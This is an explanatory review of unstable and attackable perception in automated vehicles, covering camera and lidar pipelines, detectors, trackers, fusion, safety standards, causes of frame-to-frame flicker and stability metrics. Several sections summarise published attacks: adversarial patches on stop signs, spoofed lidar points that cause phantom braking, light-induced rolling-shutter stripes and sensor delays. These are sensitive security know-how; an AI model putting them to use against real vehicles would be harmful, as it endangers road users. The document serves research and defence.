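# Unstable and Attackable Perception in Automated Vehicles: From Sensors and Processors to Neural Networks

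## How a vehicle's perception works, from sensor to planner

An automated vehicle senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Neural networks, which are programs trained on examples rather than built from hand-written rules, detect cars, people and signs in the sensor signals. The perception stack is the chain of hardware and software that turns these signals into a list of objects for the planner, the program that computes the vehicle's path and speed. The stack has two weaknesses. A network's output can change from one video frame to the next even when the scene has barely changed, and people can design inputs that mislead the network. Either kind of error may disappear at a later stage, or it may cause the vehicle to miss a stop sign or brake for no reason.

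How much such an error matters depends partly on who is driving. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the car may assist by holding its lane and keeping its distance, but a human watches the road throughout. Version 2.5 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, aimed at Level 2, and Apollo's *Perception* (2018) warned drivers to be ready at any moment to take over by turning the wheel. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions its maker specifies, such as roads, regions, weather and times of day. A Level 3 car can still ask a human to take over, but a driverless taxi at Level 4 has nobody at the wheel to notice that a pedestrian has disappeared from the object list.

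### One pedestrian, from lens to planner

Light from a pedestrian ahead passes through the camera's lens and lands on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements. Each element measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters, usually one red, one blue and two green in every block of four. A readout circuit then converts the measurements into numbers. In the common CMOS type of sensor, it often does so line by line (a rolling shutter), so the pedestrian's head and feet are captured at slightly different moments. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) trace this route in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey) and object to treating the camera as a single part. The sensor chip may already correct defective pixels, crop the image and remove noise, and automotive sensors often merge several exposures of a scene into one picture.

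The image signal processor converts this raw mosaic into an ordinary colour image. It fills in the two missing colours at every pixel from neighbouring pixels, reduces the number of bits per pixel, adjusts tone and colour, and smooths out noise. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), which tunes such a processor for object detection, models exposure as multiplying the image by 2^p, with p from −3.5 to 3.5, so brightness can change by a factor of about eleven in either direction. Software also often uses the finished image to set the sensor's exposure for the next one, forming a feedback loop. The pixel values of a stationary pedestrian can therefore differ considerably between frames.

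The system then resizes the image, because many networks expect fixed dimensions. The original YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a detector from 2016, took in images of 448 by 448 pixels. If the pedestrian is 60 pixels tall in a frame with 1,080 lines, she is only about 25 pixels tall in the image the network receives.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, explain what YOLO did with them. The network divided the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the cell containing the centre of an object had to report that object. Every cell output two boxes, each with four coordinates and a confidence value, plus one probability for each of 20 classes. That makes 98 candidate boxes per image, whatever the scene holds. The final score of a box as a pedestrian is a product:

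score = P(pedestrian | object) × P(object) × IoU

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes coincide. It is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. During training, IoU is calculated against the pedestrian's true box. On the road there is no true box, so the network estimates the last two factors together as its confidence value.

Detectors have changed a great deal since 2016, but like this one, they still output detections. Each detection is one object reported in one frame, with a class, a box and a confidence score. The score is not the probability that the detection is right, though it looks like one. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, point out that networks' confidence values are typically poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets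 worse on data unlike the training data.

The software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which documents a current open-source driving stack, gives thresholds of 0.35 for the standard lidar detector and 0.2 for a camera-based one. If a pedestrian scores 0.36 in one frame and 0.34 in the next, a threshold of 0.35 keeps the first box and removes the second, although the network's output hardly changed. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on video detection with limited computing power, lists partial occlusion, changes in light, motion blur and changes in the object's size in the image as ordinary causes of such a drop.

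The remaining boxes usually include several around the same person. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It sorts the boxes by score, keeps the best one, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the rest. The limit is a compromise, because a value low enough to remove most duplicates can also delete a real person's box when two people walk shoulder to shoulder. Some newer detectors don't need this step. *YOLO26* (2026) describes a YOLO detector that learns to output a single box per object.

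Up to this point a typical detector treats each frame on its own. The tracker adds memory. It is software that links detections across frames into tracks, one for each object. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, describe the common design, in which every track carries a short list of numbers:

x = [u, v, s, r, u̇, v̇, ṡ]

Here u and v locate the box's centre in the image, s is its scale and r is its width-to-height ratio. The dotted terms are rates of change. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, assumes that those rates stay constant and predicts where the pedestrian's box will be in the next frame. The tracker compares the new detections with all the predictions, sometimes also by appearance, and an assignment algorithm finds the best overall pairing. Each matched detection then corrects its track, and the pedestrian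 keeps her identity number. As Wu and colleagues note, a detection error does not always cause a tracking error, because the matching step may reject a box that fits no prediction. A track can also survive a missing detection for as long as the tracker's deletion rules allow.

Tracks matter because the vehicle needs speeds as well as positions, and it calculates speeds from changes between frames. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) gave the example of driver assistance that estimates the time to a collision from how fast a box grows. A box's height is inversely proportional to the distance, so at a constant closing speed the remaining time is the height divided by its rate of growth. If a box 100 pixels tall grows by 2 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second, the collision is 100/60, or about 1.7, seconds away. If the detector draws the second box one pixel too tall,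 the estimate falls to 1.1 seconds, and if it draws the box one pixel too short, the estimate rises to 3.3 seconds. Trackers reduce this effect by smoothing over several frames, but this makes them react later to a true change.

Many vehicles also carry lidar and radar. Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and measures how long the echoes take to return. This produces a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions, in which the pedestrian appears as a small cluster at a known distance. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed from how the echo differs from the outgoing signal. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), compares the limits of cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras give rich detail at low cost but perform poorly in dim light. Radar keeps working in fog and rain but resolves angles coarsely. Lidar measures depth precisely,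 but a false laser pulse can add points where there is nothing.

Sensor fusion combines these data into one estimate of the scene. In early fusion, the stack projects lidar points into the camera image and computes features from both together. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software joins a lidar box to a camera box when the two overlap enough in the image. Fusion can also happen during tracking, as in Autoware, where one tracker combines up to twelve separate streams of detections. Apollo's 2018 version relied more on the camera for an object's sideways position and more on the radar for its distance ahead.

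In Autoware, the planner receives a list of objects with their class, shape and predicted paths, but not the boxes that fell below the threshold. Each module relies on the correctness of the one before it, which Khan and colleagues call a trust assumption. However, Autoware also sends the planner the lidar points that remain after it removes the ground, so a pedestrian whom every detector missed can still appear as an obstacle, without a class or predicted path. The planner computes a trajectory from these inputs, and a control program turns the trajectory into commands such as throttle and brake, as Apollo's documentation describes for its own stack.

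The parts of the chain run at different rates. For a drone, Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates of about 30 detections, 10 planner updates and 200 flight controller updates a second. Autoware's tracker publishes 10 times a second. If a detection fails for one frame, about a thirtieth of a second, the planner may never use that frame, but a failure that lasts half a second will reach the planner several times.

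### Flicker, adversarial inputs and brittleness

Temporal instability, or flicker, occurs when a detection's presence, class, score or box changes between frames and no change in the scene explains it. For example, the pedestrian's box flickers if it comes and goes while she is in plain view, but not if it disappears because a van hides her. According to *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024), detectors that perform very well on the usual benchmarks are commonly unstable, since those benchmarks score each frame separately. In an example from the paper, a fluctuating confidence score makes boxes flicker, and the tracker then links the wrong boxes and computes an abnormal velocity.

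An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The alteration can be digital, such as a faint pattern added to the pixels, or physical, such as an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern placed in the scene. Attackers usually find the pattern by optimising it against a network.

Abrecht and colleagues call both phenomena brittleness, the tendency of a network's output to change greatly when its input changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. In one of their examples, pasting a guitar over part of a picture of a monkey causes the network to detect a person. Illumination, weather, sensor noise and deliberate attacks can have the same effect. They treat instability across frames as brittleness in a stream of data, because the detections differ greatly between consecutive frames that are nearly identical.

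The grouping makes sense as a description, because in both cases a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. It is weaker as an explanation, because the Bosch list comes from discussions among safety experts rather than an experiment, and it does not show whether a network hardened against patches will also flicker less.

### The chain of causes in ISO 21448

Two complementary safety standards apply to errors in the stack, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how they differ. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by something deviating from its specified behaviour, such as a chip failing. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. A 2019 draft of ISO 21448 covered driver assistance up to Level 2, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*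 (2021) notes that the draft was, by its own account, probably insufficient for higher levels. The full standard followed in 2022, and Abrecht and colleagues apply it to automated driving.

The standard describes an accident's origin as a chain of four links. A triggering condition, which is a circumstance in the scene, activates a functional insufficiency. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides functional insufficiencies into gaps in the specification and limits of technical performance. The affected part of the system then produces a wrong output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency, and the vehicle may behave hazardously as a result. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the triggering condition would include the pedestrian herself together with, say, fog or unusual clothing, and the functional insufficiency would be a detection rate that is too low.

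The Bosch engineers give the example of a stop sign. Somebody places an adversarial patch in the scene, which is the triggering condition. The patch activates a functional insufficiency, caused by brittleness, in the network that reads traffic signs. The network systematically misses the sign, which is the wrong output. The vehicle may then drive on without stopping, which is the hazardous behaviour.

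An error in the network's output does not always change what the vehicle does. Abrecht and colleagues also imagine a sign that requires stopping but was not in the network's training data. If the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops. Similarly, the two usual measures in research on attacks are component-level success and system-level effect, and a high rate of the first does not establish the second. Component-level success concerns the third link and is the share of frames in which an attack makes the model err. A system-level effect concerns the fourth link and is a change in what the vehicle does, such as running a stop sign.

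Working backwards from a network's output can mislead, because the same error can have different causes that need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because of a patch, an unfamiliar sign design or a layer of snow. Abrecht and colleagues therefore start with the sources of insufficiency rather than the errors. Deliberate attacks also fall under a separate discipline, cybersecurity, and Kühr and colleagues use its automotive standard, ISO 21434, to rate the risk of attacks on the camera pipeline.

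### Hardware, software and learned model

The stack has three layers, each with its own weaknesses. The hardware comprises lenses, sensors, cables and processors. The software is the code that programmers wrote by hand, including the resizing, the threshold, the tracker and most of the fusion. The learned model is the neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. The image signal processor spans the first two layers because it is hardware that engineers configure through software.

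The rolling shutter creates a hardware weakness. The sensor reads its lines one after another, so a light that switches on and off quickly brightens some lines and leaves others dark. Kühr and colleagues describe attacks that use controlled light this way to draw stripes across the image. The scene can look steadily lit to a person at the roadside.

Timing can make the software lose an object even when the neural networks make no mistake. An earlier Autoware design merged the results of two detectors before passing them to the tracker. The merging program waited for the slower detector, and if either result went missing, it output nothing for that frame, even if the other detector had found a pedestrian. By default, Autoware 2.0.0 sends each detector's results to the tracker through a separate queue, and the tracker publishes on a fixed timer even if a result is late. One optional configuration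 still places merging programs before the tracker.

*Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) provides an early measurement of instability in the learned model. It ran several detectors on the same recorded traffic video. The number of objects present hardly changed between consecutive frames, but the number of detections varied noticeably with every detector, and far more with two small versions of YOLO than with heavier networks. Because all the detectors processed the same recording, the camera cannot explain the difference between them. The number of detections also depends on how the network interacts with a hand-written rule, the score threshold. If the network's score for a pedestrian shifts slightly across that threshold, the pedestrian appears in or disappears from the output.

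## Three views of where the danger lies

Researchers broadly agree that the outputs of perception networks can flicker and that adversarial inputs can mislead the networks, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. Some locate it in the function a network has learned. Others look only at how the vehicle ultimately behaves, and still others focus on the sensors, processors and timing around the network. Few researchers hold only one of these views, but each view leads to different experiments and remedies.

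### The model view

A network's behaviour comes from training, so nobody has written it down. Abrecht and colleagues point out that two networks can meet their training goal equally well and still fail in completely different ways.

The next premise is that the learned function can change abruptly between inputs that look alike, whoever or whatever supplies them. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, put this into a formula. They took frames from videos, and human reviewers kept only those neighbouring frames that looked similar and showed the same object. A network earned credit for a frame only if it classified every similar neighbour correctly:

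accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ max_{b ∈ S(aᵢ)} error(f(b), yᵢ)

Here aᵢ is one of n frames, S(aᵢ) is the set of its similar neighbours, f is the network and yᵢ is the correct label. The error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a frame gets no credit if the network misclassifies even one neighbour. Changing only S(aᵢ), to all images within a small fixed distance of aᵢ, turns this measure of flicker into a standard measure of robustness against adversarial inputs.

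A shared formula doesn't prove a shared cause, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offer a geometric reason to expect one. Suppose that someone adds random noise to an image, and that a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

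d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the strength of the noise in each pixel value and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a typical noisy copy of it lies 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away from the original. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy. Noise spreads over all 3,072 directions, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that leads to the boundary.

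A neural network's boundary isn't flat, but most of the distances Ford and colleagues measured in several image classifiers were close to the formula's predictions. They concluded that errors in noise and adversarial errors are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Their experiments used artificial noise on still images, so applying this conclusion to a detector that flickers on the road is an extrapolation.

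The last premise concerns downstream effects. Abrecht and colleagues warn that sporadic detections and jumping scores make it harder for trackers and fusion programs to do their job. The vehicle also depends more often on something else to catch the network's errors as those errors become more frequent. It follows that engineers should make the network itself robust, so that its output stays the same when the meaning of the scene stays the same.

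### The system view

Holders of the system view start with the accident. A passenger can be hurt if the car fails to brake, and a missed detection in one frame matters only if it contributes to such an accident. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers, describes two gaps between a network's weakness and a danger on the road. The first is between the physical world and the network's input, since an attacker can put a sticker on a sign but can't set the pixel values that the camera will produce from it. The second is between the network's output and the car's behavior, since a wrong detection is dangerous only if it changes how the car drives.

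Several things besides the tracker's memory can keep a detection error from causing harm. Automatic emergency braking doesn't need to detect an object that is still far away. Driving is also a closed loop. As the car approaches a sign, its camera captures new, larger images of it, so after an error at 40 metres the system still has time to detect the sign correctly at 30.

A tracker can filter out detection errors by deleting a track only after several consecutive misses. If an attack makes the detector miss an object in 70% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance that it misses the object in all of 40 given consecutive frames is 0.7⁴⁰, less than one in a million. A tracker with a limit of 40 misses would defeat that attack almost every time. If the attack succeeds in 98% of frames, the chance rises to 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. With a limit of six misses, even the 70%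 attack has a 12% chance of reaching the limit in any given six consecutive frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used both limits, taking 40 from a research tracker and six from Apollo. Real misses tend to come in runs, because the same patch at the same distance looks much the same from frame to frame, and this favours the attacker.

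Wang and colleagues set out what an evaluation has to include before it can tell anything about driving. They call this the system model, and it has three parts:

- the rest of the driving software, from the tracker to the control program, running in a closed loop
- the physical properties of the vehicle, such as how hard it can brake and where its camera sits
- the driving situation, with its speed limit, lane layout and traffic rules, and the outcome that the attacker wants

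Together these determine the stretch of road on which errors matter. In their set-up, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so detecting the sign any closer to the stop line than that is too late. Beyond a certain distance, the detector wouldn't have found the sign even without an attack. An attack that works well outside this stretch but poorly inside it can have a high average success rate and no effect on the car.

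On this argument, component-level success rates can't show that an attack is dangerous or that a defence helps. Yet Shen and colleagues found that 74.6% of the evaluations in their survey tested only the component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, 7.4% tested the whole system, whereas all attack studies in drone security research did. These figures describe the field in early 2022, and they don't show that the attacks never tested on a whole system would have failed.

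### The cross-layer view

The cross-layer view begins with the steps before the neural network. Sensing, processing and timely data delivery can each fail, by accident or through deliberate interference, even when the network computes exactly the function it learned.

Timing is the clearest example. If lidar data arrive late but camera images arrive on time, the fusion network combines data from two different moments. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) delayed the lidar data by one second in recordings of real drives, and a widely used fusion network missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. A robustness test on altered images wouldn't have found this error, because each sensor's data were correct when recorded.

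Delays can also arise without an attacker. According to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the execution times of driving software vary strongly with the scene, the state of the hardware and the other programs running on the same processors. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the makers of deep learning software and the chips that accelerate it, who optimise for the average case, whereas a vehicle needs a limit on the worst case. The same paper notes that neural networks run on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which in turn run on a full operating system such as Linux and depend on many third-party libraries. Their developers didn't follow the programming practices used for safety-critical software, and an attacker can target any of these parts.

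The second half of the argument is that one layer can enlarge another's error. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 121 papers and drew a graph for each attack, leading from the interference through errors in individual modules to a physical consequence, with a condition on each link. In one example, an attacker injects false lidar points to make a car brake. Faking an object just in front of the car is difficult because a real object at short range returns many points, and the attacker has to imitate them all. Faking a moving object farther away is easier. If the fake object persists long enough, the tracker creates a track for it, the prediction program extends its path into the car's, and the planner brakes hard to avoid hitting an object that isn't there.

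An error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues shifted that estimate by less than a metre, again in recorded data. This made all surrounding objects appear displaced, and in one case the prediction program forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

These graphs show that a path exists. Two experts built each one by hand from published work and their own judgement. The graphs contain no probabilities, so an engineer can use them to see where a car might fail, but not how often it will. The 15 security researchers who reviewed a sample mostly found it correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty.

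### Common ground

The three camps overlap more than one would expect from their arguments. Abrecht and colleagues, who give the fullest statement of the model view for driving, write only that a wrong output may lead to hazardous behaviour. They also recommend sensor fusion, a measure outside the individual network, against both flicker and adversarial inputs. Zhang and colleagues state as plainly as Wang and colleagues do that a successful attack on a component doesn't guarantee harm. They note that Apollo smooths the recorded paths of objects before forecasting their motion and may skip the forecast for an object that barely moves, so an attack that works on a simplified research pipeline may fail on the real one.

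The system view does not imply that automated vehicles are safe from attack. Wang and colleagues first found that well-known patches on stop signs never made their simulated car run the sign. They then used what they had learned about which distances mattered to optimise new patches, which often did make the car run the sign. Their position is therefore quite different from that of a 2017 paper which claimed there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Shen and colleagues list that claim among early beliefs that later work overturned.

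There is also agreement on method. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' result as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware, where sensor and timing faults can appear alongside those of the neural network.

### The disputed questions

If flicker and adversarial error come from the same weakness, training a network against one should reduce the other. Shankar and colleagues tested a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes and found that it lost about three percentage points less accuracy on similar video frames than other models of comparable accuracy. That is a small gain if the two problems share a cause. Whether they share a cause also affects how engineers set priorities. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rated the limitations of camera networks once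 as safety hazards and once as openings for attackers, and their criticality changed with the focus. The ratings rest on its authors' judgement, not on incident data.

**Do later stages absorb errors?** The system view depends on later stages often absorbing errors, while the cross-layer view depends on them at least sometimes making errors worse. The same tracker can do both, since its memory bridges a short gap in the detections of a real pedestrian but can also keep a false object in place between two successful injections. The outcome depends largely on how long an error lasts and when it occurs. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found a lack of research on why some attacks on models do not cause system failures.

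**Do laboratory attacks work on cars on sale?** Many researchers optimise their attack patterns against a network whose internals they know. Manufacturers usually keep their networks secret, and Zhang and colleagues observe that attacks made without that knowledge tend to be weaker. But the 2024 taxonomy classed nearly all the attacks it reviewed as needing no prior knowledge of the vehicle's system. Only tests on commercial vehicles can show how well laboratory attacks work on them.

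The literature may be a poor guide to how much of the danger enters below the model. Of the 54 attack studies Shen and colleagues counted, only six went through software or networks instead of the physical scene, and none tried to delay or block a network's output. In drone research, more than half of the attack studies went through software or networks. The low count for cars could mean that these attacks are hard, or that few people had tried them by 2022.

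**Do redundancy and new architectures help?** When one sensor errs, a second can contradict it. But the program that reconciles them can also be attacked, as Khan and colleagues stress in their survey of fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that only four of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested against sensor fusion, so most published success rates don't show whether the attacks would work against it. End-to-end models are networks trained to go from sensor data to a driving path or control command. They may have no separate tracker or planner to limit the effect of an error, in which case more of the vehicle's behaviour depends on the learned function.

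Shen and colleagues found 48 papers with new attacks and eight with effective new defences, none of which prevented an attack outright. Training on adversarial inputs is the obvious defence under the model view, but Abrecht and colleagues caution that it can lower accuracy on ordinary data or weaken resistance to other disturbances. Software can also check whether detections are consistent over time and between sensors, since many attacks are too imprecise to stay consistent, though an attacker who knows about the check can try to satisfy it. A network that errs in fewer frames counts as progress under the model view, but under the system view it counts only if the car also runs fewer stop signs.

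## Why detections change from frame to frame without an attacker

*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* attributes flicker to sensor noise, slight changes in the scene, the network's sensitivity and computing steps that don't repeat exactly. Most of these disturbances are tiny, but they can change what is detected because several steps in a detector involve yes-or-no decisions that a tiny difference can reverse.

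### Small differences and hard decisions

The simplest such step is the score threshold. Suppose a network's score for a car is normally distributed with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the software discards every box that scores below 0.5. The threshold is one standard deviation below the mean, so the car goes missing in about 16% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance that the detection switches on or off between two consecutive frames would be 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%. At 30 frames a second, that is about eight switches a second, even though the score varies only slightly. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would cut the misses to about 2% but let through more false detections.

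Real frames are not independent, because whatever lowered the score in one frame, such as the background or the light, is probably still there in the next. Suppose the car is still missing in 16% of frames, but the average gap lasts ten frames. The detection disappears about once every two seconds, for a third of a second on average. If frames were independent, there would be about four gaps a second, most of them a single frame long. A tracker that easily bridges one missing frame may stop tracking the car after ten.

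The layers of the network can also amplify small shifts of the image. Most image networks downsample their data, which means they shrink it step by step, for example by keeping only the larger of every two neighbouring values. If a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, keeping the larger value of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the pattern then moves one pixel to the left, which nobody would notice, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the same step gives 1, 1, 1, 1, without the stripes.

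Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss gave this explanation in *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?* (2018). They argued that the networks ignore the sampling theorem from signal processing, which implies that fine detail must be removed before sampling more coarsely. Otherwise the detail turns into false patterns, which is called aliasing. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), Richard Zhang proposed blurring the values slightly before discarding any. In the example, the layer would first take the larger of each pair of adjacent values, moving one position at a time, then average each result with its neighbours (weights ¼, ½, ¼), and then drop every second value. If the pattern repeats, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which differ by at most 0.25 instead of 1.

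As a vehicle moves, objects constantly shift position in its camera's image. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which moving an object slightly within the image could turn a missed detection into a correct one.

Removing duplicate boxes is another hard decision. *Taming Perception Jitter* (Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp, 2026) lists candidates with nearly equal scores among the causes of unstable boxes. Two candidate boxes for one parked car might be 30 centimetres apart, with scores of 0.71 and 0.70. The software keeps the box with the higher score, so if the scores swap in the next frame, the car's reported position jumps by 30 centimetres. At ten lidar scans a second, that looks like a speed of 3 metres per second.

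Class labels can compete in the same way. *Issues in Object Detection in Videos using Common Single-Image CNNs* (Ploeger and Dasovic, 2021) shows a truck that a detector labelled as both a van and a car in one frame and missed in the next. Both labels could remain because duplicate removal commonly compares only boxes of the same class.

When the same computation gives different results in two runs, the cause is mostly rounding. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and some operations add the parts in whatever order they finish, so the same image can get very slightly different scores in two runs. This is probably a minor cause of flicker, since it changes a detection only when a score is almost exactly at the threshold or two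 candidates almost tie. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* even treats a network's outputs for a repeated frame as identical.

### Noise, exposure and sparse points

The input also differs from frame to frame, even when nothing in the scene moves. Photons arrive at random moments, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, its count varies by about √N. This variation is 1% of the count for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons but 10% for one that collects 100, which is why images taken in the dark look grainy.

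*Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* separated the causes by eliminating them one at a time. Model cars and people were placed in front of a fixed surveillance camera, so that nothing moved, and a YOLO detector was run on each frame. The main measure was the change in the number of correct detections between two consecutive frames, divided by the number of objects present. With compressed video and a fluorescent lamp, the largest change was 17.4%. Without compression it was 13.0%, and with a flicker-free lamp as well it fell to 8.7%.

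The researchers suspected that the automatic settings of the camera, which they call an "unintentional adversary", caused much of the rest. The camera continually adjusts its exposure time and gain (the amplification of the signal) so that the video looks smooth to people. Users can set only upper limits. The largest change was 13.0% when the researchers allowed exposures of up to a quarter of a second, and 8.7% when they set the limit to 1/120 of a second.

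The evidence for that is indirect. The researchers couldn't see which exposure the camera chose for each frame, and a lower limit can change the brightness and noise of every image as well as the variation between images. Some fluctuation remained at the lower limit too, and sensor noise may account for part of it. The experiment used surveillance cameras in a laboratory, while a car's camera has to adjust to tunnels and oncoming headlights. On a recording of real traffic, where the researchers couldn't control any of these factors, the same measure reached 42.1%.

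Findings on how compression affects consistency seem to conflict. Shankar and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses in the worst of several similar frames. The loss was 14.6 percentage points with all frames included and between 10.2 and 14.4 when they removed one type of compressed frame at a time, and they judged compression to be a minor cause. Tung and colleagues found that corrections such as WEBP, a lossy format for still images, could make detectors up to 5.1% more consistent. The results may differ because WEBP treats every frame alike and smooths away noise. Video compression, by contrast, stores some frames in full and others as changes relative to their neighbours, so two frames of the same scene can contain different artefacts.

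Lidar beams leave the sensor at fixed angles, so the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car that returns 800 points at 10 metres returns about 32 at 50 metres and eight at 100. The beams hit slightly different places in each scan, and often only one side of the car reflects them, so the network has to estimate the rest of the bounding box. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, stability increased with the number of points up to about 125, then levelled off. Detections of vehicles with unusual proportions, such as buses and trams, were also less stable, which the paper attributes partly to their rarity in the training data.

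### Measuring flicker

Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, doesn't measure these changes. To calculate it, one sorts all detections in a test set by score, then computes precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector has found) at every score level. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Shuffling a video's frames wouldn't change the result, because the calculation doesn't use their order. A box also counts as correct whenever it is close enough to the true one, so small movements within this tolerance don't lower average precision.

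Tung and colleagues illustrate the problem with two nearly identical images of the same two objects. One detector finds the same object in both images, so its output is steady. Another finds one object in the first image and only the other object in the second, so its detections of both flicker. Both detectors find half the objects in each image, so that fraction doesn't distinguish them. Counting the detections in each frame, as the camera study did, doesn't distinguish them either, because the count is always one.

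The accuracy measure that Shankar and colleagues defined over neighbouring frames captures such changes, because a network gets no credit for a frame if it makes an error on any similar neighbour. They built 3,139 sets of similar images, drawing neighbours from up to ten frames on either side, about a third of a second each way. The accuracy of a standard classifier of the time fell from 67.5% on the central frames to 52.5% on the worst neighbours. For three object detectors, mean average precision (the average over all classes) fell by a median of 14 points. Most of that drop remained when the researchers ignored the class and scored only the boxes, so the detectors were misplacing objects as well as mislabelling them. The researchers also cite reports linking flickering classifications to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

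The standard classifier got all of the 20 or so frames right in about half of the sets. If its errors had been independent, the probability of doing so for any one set would have been about 0.675²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Its errors were therefore heavily concentrated on particular objects and scenes.

Detection consistency, the measure Tung and colleagues propose, follows individual objects from one frame to the next:

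C = (|G| − |M₁₂| − |M₂₁|) / |G|

Here G is the set of real objects present in both frames, M₁₂ contains those the detector found in the first frame and missed in the second, and M₂₁ contains those it missed in the first and found in the second. If two people appear in both frames and the detector loses one of them, C is 0.5. The consistency of four widely used detectors, averaged over all pairs of consecutive frames, ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. At 30 frames a second, a consistency of 97.1% means that each object's detection switches on or off nearly once a second on average, and 83.2% means about five times a second. A detector that never finds anything would score 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

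Consistency records whether a detection is there, but not whether its box jumps about. The Stability Index (SI), which *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* introduced for three-dimensional boxes, covers both. For each real object, software selects the best-matching detection in two consecutive frames and places both boxes relative to a common reference box, which cancels out the object's true movement. It then compares four properties separately:

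- location, as the IoU of two boxes that differ only in the position of their centres
- extent, as the IoU of two boxes that differ only in length, width and height
- heading, as the IoU of two boxes that differ only in direction, or 0 if the directions are 45 degrees or more apart
- confidence, as 1 minus the change in score, with the change expressed as a fraction of the range that the detector's scores normally cover

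The index combines them as

SI = confidence × (location + extent + heading) / 3

Suppose the box of a car 2 metres wide jumps sideways by 20 centimetres between frames. The location part is then 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. If the score also drops by 0.2, in a detector whose scores normally span a range of 0.9, the confidence part is 0.78. With extent and heading unchanged, the index is 0.78 × (0.82 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.73. Confidence multiplies the average of the other three parts, so it counts for more than any one of them. The index measures only changes, so a box that is always half a metre too far to the left gets a perfect 1.

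The paper applied the index to 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings. The results for five of them are shown below as percentages. Accuracy here is average precision weighted by how well the predicted heading matches the true one.

| Detector | Accuracy, vehicles | SI, vehicles | SI, pedestrians | SI, cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 72.60 | 81.37 | 63.07 | 67.21 |
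| CenterPoint | 73.73 | 80.52 | 68.40 | 68.40 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 77.19 | 84.26 | 69.50 | 73.23 |
| DSVT | 78.82 | 84.90 | 74.58 | 76.20 |
| TransFusion (lidar and camera) | 79.00 | 82.32 | 69.11 | 70.35 |

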